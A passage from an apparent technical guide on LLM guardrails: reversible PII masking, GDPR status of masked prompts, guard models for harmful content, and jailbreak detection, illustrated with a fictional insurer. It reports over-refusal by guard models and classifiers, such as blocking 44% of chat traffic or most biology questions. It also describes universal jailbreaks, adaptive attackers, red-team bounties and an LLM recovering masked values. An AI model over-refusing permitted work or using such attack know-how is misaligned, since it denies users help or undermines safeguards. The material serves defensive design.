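| False values | "karen holt here, HN-731906. peter lane fixed the pipe, maria soto dried the floor. pay peter lane £640 and ask maria soto for an invoice" | The same, from text that reads like an ordinary message |

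Blocking suits data that the assistant never needs. Morpht's *Protecting PII in Drupal AI* (2026) describes a set-up for Australian government websites that stops the call when it detects a passport or Medicare number and asks the visitor to remove the personal information. A false alarm then leaves the visitor with no answer, whereas replacement would remove only one value. Morpht's sample pattern for tax file numbers matches any standalone number of eight or nine digits, so a harmless order number could stop a request. The insurer can't sensibly block policy numbers, because customers have to give them.

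Deleting personal data or replacing it with a generic mask is adequate for text that nobody will need to restore, such as a sample of complaints for staff training. Numbered placeholders are the better default for live requests because they keep track of who did what.

### A reversible mapping

Numbered placeholders and false values are reversible as long as the application remembers what each one replaced. For Whitfield's message, the insurer's code would work as follows:

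1. Normalise each value so that trivial differences don't produce two tokens. Convert names to lower case, strip the spaces from phone numbers and change +44 to 0.
2. Assign a token. If the conversation's map already contains the value, reuse its token. Otherwise take the next free number, such as [PERSON_2].
3. Store the map, encrypted, where neither the model nor the logs can reach it. Keep a properly spelled version of each value for display, or the reply will open with "Dear dana whitfield".
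4. Call the model with the masked text and an instruction to copy placeholders exactly.
5. Restore the values. Find every token in the answer and insert the stored value, in a single pass so that the code never searches text it has just inserted.
6. Discard the map when the conversation ends, along with any backups.

If the model writes "I've requested £640 for [PERSON_2]", Whitfield reads "I've requested £640 for Tomasz Reid".

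### Where the mapping breaks

A conversation may refer to the same person by full name and by first name alone. In the scheme that Yashwant and colleagues used, "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" share a token but "Andre" alone gets a new one, so the model treats them as two people. If Whitfield later asks "has tomasz had his money?", the assistant may reply that it has no record of [PERSON_4]. The insurer can link a lone first name to a full name when only one person in the conversation fits. When two people fit, the assistant should ask which one is meant, because a wrong guess could send the money to the wrong person.

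Models sometimes alter placeholders, for example by writing "Person 2" or by translating the label when the customer writes in French. A search that allows for such changes can restore many of them, and the application can hold back any answer that still contains something shaped like a placeholder. If the application uses false names instead, a leftover one is harder to detect because it looks like any other name.

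Chats add another problem because the application usually resends the conversation with every new message. If it resends the restored version on Whitfield's screen, the names it masked on the first turn reach the provider on the second. The application therefore needs a restored history for display and a masked one for the model. It also has to keep the same map throughout, or [PERSON_1] could mean Whitfield in one message and the plumber in the next.

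The payment function can't use a placeholder like [PERSON_2], so ordinary code has to restore the values in a tool call just before it runs the function, then mask the result before adding it to the prompt. The insurer should decide separately for each tool whether to restore the values. Its own payment system needs the plumber's name, but an outside search engine probably doesn't. Sometimes the model needs a fact about the value instead of the value itself. For example, the model can't tell from [DATE_OF_BIRTH_1] whether a customer is over 65, but the application can work that out and add it to the prompt.

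False values can also belong to real people. *SurrogateShield*, a design described below, generates card numbers that pass the Luhn check and US Social Security numbers in a valid format. It prevents the same false value from appearing twice in a session but doesn't check whether the value belongs to somebody. If restoration failed, an assistant could give Whitfield a stranger's phone number or send her claim to a stranger's email address. Reserved values prevent this for some types of data, although none exist for names. Nobody can register example.com, and the UK regulator Ofcom sets aside the phone numbers 07700 900000 to 900999 for television and radio drama.

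### SurrogateShield and the cost of masking

SurrogateShield runs on the user's device, between the user and the model provider. It replaces each detected value with a random false one of the same type, and keeps one conversation history for display and another for the model. It stores each conversation's map between the real and false values in an encrypted file with its own key. The encryption protects the map if the laptop is lost, but not if malware can read the device's memory.

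Restoration takes up to three passes. The first looks for each false value exactly as generated, starting with the longest. If "Ashley Wise" doesn't appear in full, the second pass looks for "Ashley" or "Wise" alone. The third looks for approximate matches to anything still missing. The second pass skips any name the first pass found, because it might otherwise change "Ashley County" in the same answer. So if an answer uses "Ashley Wise" once and "Ashley" afterwards, the user still sees the false first name. The paper reports no restoration failures in its 1,124 test queries but recommends monitoring for them in production.

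Answering some questions requires the real value. If someone asks for a nearby pharmacy, a false address would send them to the wrong city, so for such queries the system only changes the house number by two to eight. It masks the address fully if the message mentions a sensitive subject such as HIV, abortion or domestic violence.

The paper compares this design with Presidio's default placeholders.

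| Measure | Presidio placeholders | SurrogateShield |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the masked query to the original | 81.59% | 94.85% |
| Original values that an LLM recovered | 3 of 196 | 0 of 196 |
| Average local processing time | 23.50 ms | 25.89 ms |

The similarity figures come from BERTScore, which compares the numerical representations that a language model gives to the words in two texts. They are weak evidence that false values lead to better answers, because the test compared only the questions, and a false name naturally looks more like a real name than a bracketed label does. Presidio's default labels are also unnumbered, so two people in one message both become [PERSON]. Numbered placeholders would keep them distinct, but the paper didn't test them. Yashwant and colleagues also leave the effect of placeholders on answer quality to future work. An insurer could test this effect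 fairly cheaply by running a few hundred old questions both ways and having claims staff compare the answers without knowing which method produced each one.

In the recovery test, Claude Haiku tried to work out the original values in 100 masked queries. It was told that a masking tool was in use and which types of data the tool had replaced. It recovered one name and two places from the placeholder versions, and nothing from the versions masked with the other method. If both methods leaked equally, all three recoveries would come from the same method about a quarter of the time, so the difference may be chance. The paper also reports that no real value reached the provider in any test query. But the team tuned its detection thresholds on the same queries, which Claude Sonnet had generated, so the tool will probably do worse on real traffic.

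Neither method hides an identity that the rest of the message reveals. The paper's example is a user who says they are the only radiologist at a particular hospital. SurrogateShield also warns about ten risky combinations of details. One of them, a US postcode with a date of birth and a gender, is enough to single out 87% of Americans, according to research by Latanya Sweeney that the paper cites.

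### Copies outside the prompt

Yashwant and colleagues recommend masking before the model call, not only before logging. The provider, the application logs and the traces (step-by-step records that developers use for debugging) then all receive the same masked text. But a web server log, an error report or the chat database may have saved the raw message before it was masked.

Restoring personal data also creates new copies of it. The tool call that pays the plumber contains his real name, and so does the answer on Whitfield's screen. The insurer should log the masked version of both and let the payment system store the real name, which it has to do anyway.

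Retrieval indexes, which an application searches for relevant documents, need the same care. SurrogateShield masks documents before indexing them and masks each question before searching. It keeps one shared map for all indexed documents to restore their values in answers. That is reasonable on one person's device, but in the insurer's system a shared map could put another customer's details into Whitfield's answer whenever the model repeated the wrong token. The insurer should restore only values from documents that she is allowed to see. It also has to use the same replacements in the index and the question, or a search for the plumber's name will find nothing. A simpler method is to select Whitfield's documents by her account in an ordinary database and then search only those.

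Some personal data first appears in the response. A tool may have returned an unmasked record, or the model may invent a plausible phone number. The map has no entry for these values, so an output rail has to find them. It should run before restoration, while Whitfield's own details are still placeholders and any personal data it finds must be new. If the details were replaced with false values instead of placeholders, the rail also has to ignore the false values in the map, or it will flag them.

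### Masked prompts under the GDPR

Suppose the insurer also sells policies in Ireland, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separate and protect. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous data, which doesn't relate to any identifiable person. A masked prompt with a stored map is at best pseudonymised, and it remains personal data for the insurer, which holds the map.

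The model provider has no map, so its legal position is less clear. The leading case is EDPS v SRB, on which the Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, ruled on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a failed Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte, and several people complained that it hadn't told them. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that pseudonymised data isn't personal data in every case and for everyone, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying people. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the comments would be non-personal for Deloitte only if it could neither reverse the pseudonymisation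 nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking.

The court also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify who wrote them. By the same reasoning, the insurer has to tell customers that it sends their data to an outside provider, however well it masks the prompts.

The ruling probably changes little for a typical model provider. Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Data that is personal for the controller is also personal for its processor, according to the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. In one example, an agency that analyses customer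 records for a retailer must treat them as personal data because the retailer can identify the customers. A provider that only answers the insurer's requests is in much the same position.

A provider that used the prompts for its own purposes, such as training a model, would be judged by its own ability to identify people, including with help from anyone it is reasonably likely to pass the data to. A contractual promise not to identify anyone wouldn't be enough by itself, because the EDPB doesn't treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law.

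The draft also makes it hard to call masked logs anonymous. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous records and nobody handles them separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data, so a few names that the detector missed could make an entire log personal data. Discarding the map may not make the logs anonymous either, because the insurer still has its claims records, and probably only one of them combines a pipe that burst on that Sunday with a £640 invoice. The EDPB tells controllers to avoid words such as "anonymous" and "de-identified" while people are still identifiable.

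These guidelines are not final, and the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this change in their October 2026 negotiating position and added standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations couldn't begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position.

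Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) quotes a recital from the June version of the member states' draft, under which a controller or processor would assess whether a person is identifiable based on its own actual capabilities. A provider without the map could use that wording to argue that masked prompts aren't personal data in its hands, although recitals only guide how a law is interpreted. For now, the insurer should treat masked prompts as personal data and have a processor contract with its provider.

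## Filtering toxic and otherwise harmful content

Whether a sentence is harmful depends on who wrote it, who will read it and what the application is for, whereas a card number is personal data wherever it appears. Developers therefore need a written policy on what counts as harmful before they choose a content filter. Without one, nobody can tell whether the filter has misclassified a text.

### Turning "violence" into rules

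Category names alone are too vague to apply. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba with a category called "Violent". The category covers both detailed instructions for violence, including how to make or obtain weapons, and depictions of violence, so a bomb recipe and a murder scene in a crime novel would get the same label.

Dana Whitfield's insurer will rarely see either. But its customers do report burglaries and assaults, and now and then one of them threatens a claims handler. The insurer could split the category like this:

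| Rule | Catch | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Threats against a real person | "I know where your claims handler parks and I'll break his legs" | "My neighbour says he'll break my legs" and "this hold music is killing me" |
| Help with violence | Instructions for making a weapon | A question about whether the policy covers a stolen shotgun |
| Praise for violence | "Whoever burned that mosque down deserves a medal" | "Somebody burned our mosque down, are we covered?" |
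| Graphic description | Gore that has nothing to do with a claim | A customer's or doctor's account of an injury |

The examples in a policy matter more than the names of its rules. Two people could disagree about whether the remark about hold music is a threat, but not once the policy lists it as an example. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a guard model from the French company Mistral, sets out 52 test categories on similar lines. The categories don't overlap, they separate types of harm rather than degrees of severity, and their names describe actions. If categories overlap, two careful labellers can put the same message in different categories and both be right.

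Other products need different rules. A novelist's writing tool should allow gore and threats between characters, but it should still block working instructions for a weapon, which are just as usable when a character recites them. A medical service has to discuss wounds, overdoses and sexual health frankly, and needs a strict rule about unproven treatments. A children's tutor should keep gore out of stories without refusing to teach the Second World War. If a child tells the tutor that somebody is hitting them, the filter must not block the message, because it should reach a responsible adult. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) similarly notes that text suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could do harm on a mental-health platform.

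There is no standard set of categories for harmful content. Calvi and colleagues' training categories divide sexual content mainly by how explicit it is, while their test categories divide it by consent. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on another Alibaba guard model, describes relabelling public datasets under one scheme of 28 categories. Some examples changed from safe to unsafe or vice versa, and the team removed about 10% of the data for this reason. Two filters can therefore disagree about a message while each correctly applies its own policy, and a benchmark that ranks them partly measures how closely each filter's policy matches the benchmark's.

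### Classifiers that return category scores

The design that takes the least compute uses an encoder, a language model that turns a whole text into numbers instead of writing a reply. A small classifier then converts those numbers into a score for each category. For "you useless idiots, the kitchen is flooded and nobody has rung", it might return 0.91 for insult, 0.04 for threat and 0.01 for sexual content. The insurer can set a separate threshold for each score, so it can tolerate insults from customers with flooded kitchens and still act on threats. The classifier can only score categories it was trained on.

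*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares an encoder called LEG with ARBITER, the paper's own eight-billion-parameter guard model. Both were trained on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of labelled prompts. On held-out prompts from AEGIS 2.0, the larger version of LEG had an F1 score of 87.5% and ARBITER 87.2%. On WildGuardMix, which neither was trained on, LEG scored 79.0% and ARBITER 84.2%. A company with plenty of labelled traffic may therefore need nothing bigger than an encoder, if it keeps checking whether the traffic has changed.

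Perspective API, the comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has the same kind of output. The vendor directory entry *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)* lists toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack and profanity among the attributes the API scores. Google released it in 2017, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't offer direct help with migration. Jigsaw's stated reason is that AI has evolved and fewer people want a standalone tool for this task. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, participants recommend moving to general LLMs.

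A site that still depends on Perspective can't reuse its thresholds unchanged with a replacement, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. In the remaining weeks, it should run both classifiers on the same comments and save both sets of scores, since nobody will be able to compare them on new text after Perspective closes.

### Guard models with fixed categories

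A guard model with fixed categories usually writes a short verdict instead of scoring every category. Inan and colleagues meant developers to edit Llama Guard's categories in the prompt, but *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists every tested version as lacking support for user-defined categories. The newest of these is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2025 that also accepts images. Developers who add a category to Llama Guard should assume that it doesn't work until a test shows otherwise.

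Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and has nine categories. For each message it returns a severity level and a category, and for a response it also indicates whether the assistant refused. A separate version checks text while the main model is still generating it. Unusually, Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" level between "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy. In strict mode the application treats controversial text as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. The insurer could therefore make the filter more or less tolerant without retraining it.

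The Qwen Team had few examples of controversial text, so it used disagreement between models to find more:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half, train one severe model and one lenient model by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Let each pair of models label the half that it didn't train on.
4. Mark an example as controversial if the severe and lenient models disagree.

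The label mostly identifies text near the boundary between safe and unsafe. It doesn't mean that people disagreed about the text, and it doesn't correspond to a specific rule that a company might want to relax.

The choice of mode can matter more than the choice of model. These are F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version on English prompts:

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
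| WildGuardTest | 88.9% | 85.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2% | 86.3% |

The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0%, calculated by taking the better mode for each benchmark. A live application has to pick one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, another guard model in the same comparison.

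### Guard models that read the policy as text

Some newer guard models accept any written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes a policy and a text, writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, and then classifies the text. The insurer could paste in its table of rules almost unchanged.

Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, has three billion parameters and answers one yes-or-no question at a time. Its prompt has three fields. The insurer could use the first to tell the model that the messages come from home insurance customers, who are often upset, and that it should flag only clear violations. The second field holds the question, "Does the writer threaten to hurt a real person?", and the third holds the message.

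The verdict takes a single forward pass, which means that the model processes the prompt once and writes no reasoning. The pass gives every token that could come next a number z, called a logit. Ordinary code ignores all of them except those for "yes" and "no", and calculates

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

This is the same as dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, "no" 0.20, and all other tokens a combined 0.20. The score is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the rail flags the message.

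Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* shows how much a message's score depends on the question put to the model. One sample message, which calls the reader an idiot and warns that they'll get what's coming to them, scores 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech against a protected group. Another, a request for a scary story about monsters that eat people, scores 0.531 under a policy for children under ten, so a small change in the threshold would reverse the verdict. The model card, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, advises developers to ask about one policy per call. It also allows a single question covering a list of categories, but the insurer couldn't tell from the answer which rule the message broke.

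Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral to answer the specific question it was given instead of flagging anything unpleasant. They had an LLM rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one, then trained Shieldstral on each text with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A version trained only on public datasets caught 46% of violations in unfamiliar categories. After the additional training, it caught 95%, but its precision fell from 91% to 76%. The finished model, which combines several trained versions, scored an F1 of 91.3% on a separate test of unfamiliar categories, compared with 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. The two tied at 84.9% on ordinary text benchmarks.

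Changing an existing rule is harder than adding a new one. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports one test that added rules for an online shop and another that widened or narrowed familiar categories.

| Model | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | Changed rules: recall | Changed rules: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
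| Qwen3-32B, a general model, with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |

YuFeng-XGuard's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard isn't surprising, because its developers built both tests and trained the model on similar rule changes. The last column is more worrying because at least a third of every model's alarms were wrong. The models had probably learned a broader version of the category, so they kept flagging text that the new wording allowed. If the insurer adds an exception for customers who describe their own injuries, it should test that exception directly, because a model that applies the main rule well may still ignore it.

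### Why prompts and responses need separate judgments

A harmless question can get a harmful answer, as when an assistant recommended stealing a tiger. A harmful question can also get a harmless answer, such as a refusal when a customer asks how to fake a burglary. A single verdict on the whole exchange would not distinguish between these cases.

Qwen3Guard checks prompts for harmful topics and attempts to obtain an unsafe answer, and checks responses for harmful information or advice that the model has given. Its "jailbreak" label applies only to prompts, because a successful jailbreak produces a response that belongs in one of the other categories.

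A guard model often can't judge a response without reading the prompt. "Yes, two should be enough" could refer to coats of paint or to sleeping tablets. But a model that reads both may flag an appropriate refusal because the prompt was harmful. To prevent this, YuFeng-XGuard splits each training explanation into two parts, one that assesses only the prompt and one that assesses only the response. Its tests also use different thresholds, 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

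Guard models that classify prompts well don't necessarily classify responses well. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute Ai2, scored an F1 of 86.4% on prompts and 69.9% on responses.

### TRACE: 18 guard models on the same text

That benchmark, TRACE, also covers reasoning traces, the working that some models write before their answer. Wu and colleagues collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe, and had four models respond. Two of the four were modified versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. Three other LLMs labelled everything by majority vote, with people stepping in where none of the majority could point to verifiable evidence in the text. The team then ran 18 guard models on the results. These are F1 scores for seven of them:

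| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| PolyGuard, 8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Models with similar scores can fail in opposite ways. The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe text that a model lets through, or 100% minus its recall. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 had much higher false-positive than false-negative rates, so they mostly blocked too much. Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard mostly let too much through.

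The best-balanced models still made many errors of both kinds. On prompts, PolyGuard missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. On responses, YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. At that rate the insurer would block 148 of every 1,000 harmless answers, which is too many. Real answers about burst pipes should be easier to recognise as harmless than those in TRACE, but the insurer would have to measure that on its own traffic.

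YuFeng-XGuard also had an advantage because TRACE takes its unsafe prompts and risk categories from S-Eval, a dataset that YuFeng-XGuard's developers used as a key source of training data and as their default policy. The safe prompts come from a different collection, made up of real chats, so a guard model could partly tell the two groups apart by style. These problems make the ranking a weak basis for choosing between the top few models, but they less easily account for the gap between those models and the Llama Guard series.

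Reasoning traces were the hardest to judge, with an average F1 of 66.3%, compared with 75.8% for prompts and 70.5% for responses. A model can work through a harmful method in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. An application that shows the reasoning to users needs a rail for it, and one tested only on answers may not be accurate enough.

### Guard models that reason before judging

Written reasoning should help a guard model judge text whose meaning depends on context, but it makes every check slower. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) compares three guard models, each with eight billion parameters, on one graphics processor.

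| Guard model | How it decides | Average F1 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Verdict only | 75.6% | 111 ms |
| GuardReasoner | Written reasoning, then verdict | 83.8% | 4,408 ms |
| CoLaGuard | Hidden reasoning, then verdict | 83.8% | 342 ms |

CoLaGuard, the team's model, first learns to write out its reasoning. Training then replaces the written steps, one at a time, with internal steps in which the model feeds its numerical state back in as input. The trained model takes six internal steps before giving a verdict. This removes most of the delay but leaves no readable reasoning.

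The eight-point gain over Llama Guard 3 can't all be due to reasoning. GuardReasoner and CoLaGuard were trained on 127,000 examples drawn partly from the same collections as the test sets, and Llama Guard 3 wasn't. Islam and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by training the same base model on the same prompts with and without reasoning. With standard training, plain reasoning lowered the F1 score in all nine combinations of training and test data. They attribute this to standard training giving every token equal weight, so a one-word verdict has little influence compared with a long passage of reasoning.

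To address this problem, ARBITER generates a short argument that the prompt is safe and another that it's unsafe, then gives a verdict. Its training scores the reasoning and the verdict separately, so that adding reasoning doesn't reduce the weight given to the verdict. It beat the version without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations, but took 0.664 seconds per prompt instead of 0.067. The team didn't test the new training method without reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from the method alone.

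Reasoning seems most useful for unfamiliar policies. That would fit the results for gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that beat Shieldstral on new categories but only tied with it on ordinary benchmarks. However, gpt-oss-safeguard is nearly seven times the size of Shieldstral. The insurer could use a fast verdict for most messages and reasoning for those that score close to the threshold.

YuFeng-XGuard instead gives its verdict in the first token and writes an explanation afterwards only if the application requests one. The explanation can't improve a verdict already given, but it may help staff who review the case. Reviewers shouldn't rely on it too heavily, however. Wu and colleagues compared the explanations of three guard models with the passages that justified the correct labels, and the best overlap was a word-level F1 score of 14.9%.

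### Harmless text that looks harmful

Filters often react to alarming words even when the text is harmless. The XSTest prompt set tests for this with harmless sentences, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Insurance customers often write this way, for example when they report that a boiler exploded or a storm killed the power. One remedy is to train on pairs of prompts that look alike but differ in meaning. The Qwen Team paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a cake recipe, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat "how to make" as a sign of danger.

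A version of ARBITER wrongly flagged only 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and Islam and colleagues conclude that it has no tendency to over-refuse. But in their appendix, the same version wrongly flagged 38.5% of the safe prompts in AEGIS 2.0, which follows a different policy from the one the model learned. XSTest may also have become too easy. In *YuFeng-XGuard*'s comparison, the best F1 score was 94.8% on XSTest but only 41.9% on a newer over-refusal benchmark. A good result on XSTest shows that a filter handles one kind of false alarm, but the insurer still needs to test the filter on several hundred of its own harmless messages.

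Identity terms cause a related error. Hateful posts mention gay people, Muslims and Black people more often than ordinary posts do, so a classifier can learn to treat these words as evidence of hate. If a customer asks whether the policy covers "me and my husband, we're a gay couple", the message may then get a higher toxicity score than the same question from a woman about her husband. Dialect can have a similar effect if labellers mistake unfamiliar slang or friendly swearing for abuse, because the classifier learns their mistake. Researchers have measured differences between groups in Perspective's scores but have not been able to explain them.

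The insurer can test for this bias by taking a few hundred harmless messages, changing only the identity term in each, and comparing the scores of the two versions. For dialect, it needs people who speak the dialect to rewrite the messages and to check the training labels. If one version consistently scores higher, the filter is biased, even if its overall F1 is high. Calvi and colleagues address part of the problem in training by pairing a text that attacks one group with questions about other groups, which teaches the model to check who the target is. This doesn't cover messages that mention a group without attacking anybody.

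Quoted abuse is hard to filter because the words really are abusive. Whitfield might paste in a threatening text from a builder and ask whether her legal cover applies. A policy worded as "Does this contain a threat?" would flag her message, while "Does the writer threaten somebody?" gives a policy-reading model a reason to allow it. Fiction also needs an exception, but a narrow one. Wu and colleagues describe one failure in which gpt-oss-safeguard passed crude sexual material because it read the comic framing as harmless humour. In another, it flagged general information about investment products as unqualified financial advice, which would be an expensive mistake for an insurer that also sells savings plans.

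An application should flag conversations with people in distress rather than block them. If an insurance customer writes that since the flood she can't see the point in anything, the policy should also require the assistant to give a crisis number, and an output rail can check that it did. Mistral gives Shieldstral a similar conversation and asks whether the assistant failed to offer crisis resources or gave harmful advice. The score is 0.018, low enough for the reply to pass. The insurer would learn much less from asking whether the conversation mentions suicide.

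### Languages with less training data

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages account for more than 94% of its training data, and Chinese and English alone make up almost half. Shieldstral's model card names only 12 languages, and Mistral warns that reliability varies among the languages in the model's training data.

A model can understand the languages in a multilingual test and still score low. On the prompts of RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, the largest Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 84.8% in strict mode and 48.9% in loose mode, according to *YuFeng-XGuard*. Both modes were tested on the same languages, so most of the gap must come from what each mode counts as harmful. Guard models also don't always score best in English. In TRACE, 17 of the 18 guard models scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones.

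To improve the model in languages it handled less well, YuFeng-XGuard's developers translated labelled conversations and discarded any whose label no longer fitted. They also trained the model to translate a message into a widely used language before explaining its verdict. The insurer can similarly run both the original message and a translation through its filter, though translation may soften an insult or miss a slang threat. Before it opens the chat to Polish customers, it should have Polish speakers write and label harmful and harmless examples for each of its rules, then compare the filter's error rates with those for English.

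## Detecting jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak detector looks for attempts to get harmful help. A toxicity filter can miss these attempts because it looks for text that is harmful in itself, and the message may be polite, technical or apparently about something else. For example, a customer of the insurer who wants advice on staging a fire has good reason to make his request sound innocent.

Someone attempting a jailbreak can see when the rail blocks him and adapt his next attempt, whereas an angry customer rarely cares whether a filter notices an insult. If a detector catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a good detector may stop every variation on one idea, while a patient attacker learns from each block. Even so, recall on a fixed list of old jailbreaks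 is a poor guide to how a detector will do against someone who is trying to beat it.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define in *Constitutional Classifiers* as prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. They illustrate the danger with a harmful project that takes 50 steps. With an unguarded model, an attacker completes each step with a probability of 0.95. The guarded model gives a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed answer the other 40%, and the half-detailed answers work half the time. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing drops from 7.7% to about 0.0002%. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a safeguard that lets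 some answers through can still be worth having.

### Small classifiers and moderation services

The simplest detectors are small classifiers trained on known jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested one of these, Meta's PromptGuard, which caught between 53% and 76% of the attempts in several groups of jailbreaks. PromptGuard flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4's low rate is less impressive than it looks, because the tool also erred mostly by letting too much through in the TRACE benchmark.

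The paper's own system searches a store of known jailbreaks for ones similar in meaning to the prompt. It caught every attempt in two groups that reuse a fixed wording, and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. This is a sensible way to stop people who copy a published jailbreak, and an operator can add a new example to such a store within minutes. It will probably do worse on a jailbreak that resembles nothing in the store.

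Moderation services have started to include a jailbreak category alongside violence and hate. Mistral Moderation 2, released in March, offers one free of charge and can read up to 128,000 tokens at once (Mistral, 2026). That is enough for a very long conversation, which matters because an attack can develop over many turns. *SafeDream* (2026) notes that guard models that judge every turn independently can detect an attack only after harmful content has appeared. The insurer should therefore send its detector the recent conversation, not just the latest message.

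### Training data from a written constitution

The most thoroughly documented jailbreak detectors come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its Constitutional Classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a written policy that lists both restricted and permitted content. The 2025 version covered weapons, and its developers trained it as follows:

1. Write the constitution. In the chemical weapons version, the restricted part covers subjects such as obtaining banned chemicals, and the permitted part covers common medicines, school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking.
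2. Have an LLM write questions on all of these subjects, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The team used a model without the usual training to refuse, and a second model removed any refusals that still occurred.
3. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and putting them into the form of known jailbreaks.
4. Have an LLM invent further jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping only those that work on an unguarded model, because poor examples can make the classifier worse.
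5. Add a large number of ordinary harmless conversations. The team got these from contractors, not from users.
6. Fine-tune one LLM to classify prompts and another to classify responses.

When the policy changes, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new data instead of collecting and labelling thousands of real messages. The part of the constitution that describes permitted uses turned out to be especially important for reducing false alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Similarly, the insurer's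 policy on arson should list the fire questions that honest customers ask, such as whether the cover includes damage from a candle.

The 2025 paper describes tests of two different systems. For the first, a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and the team estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat site, so it was unusable as a product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that a bounty programme on the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak.

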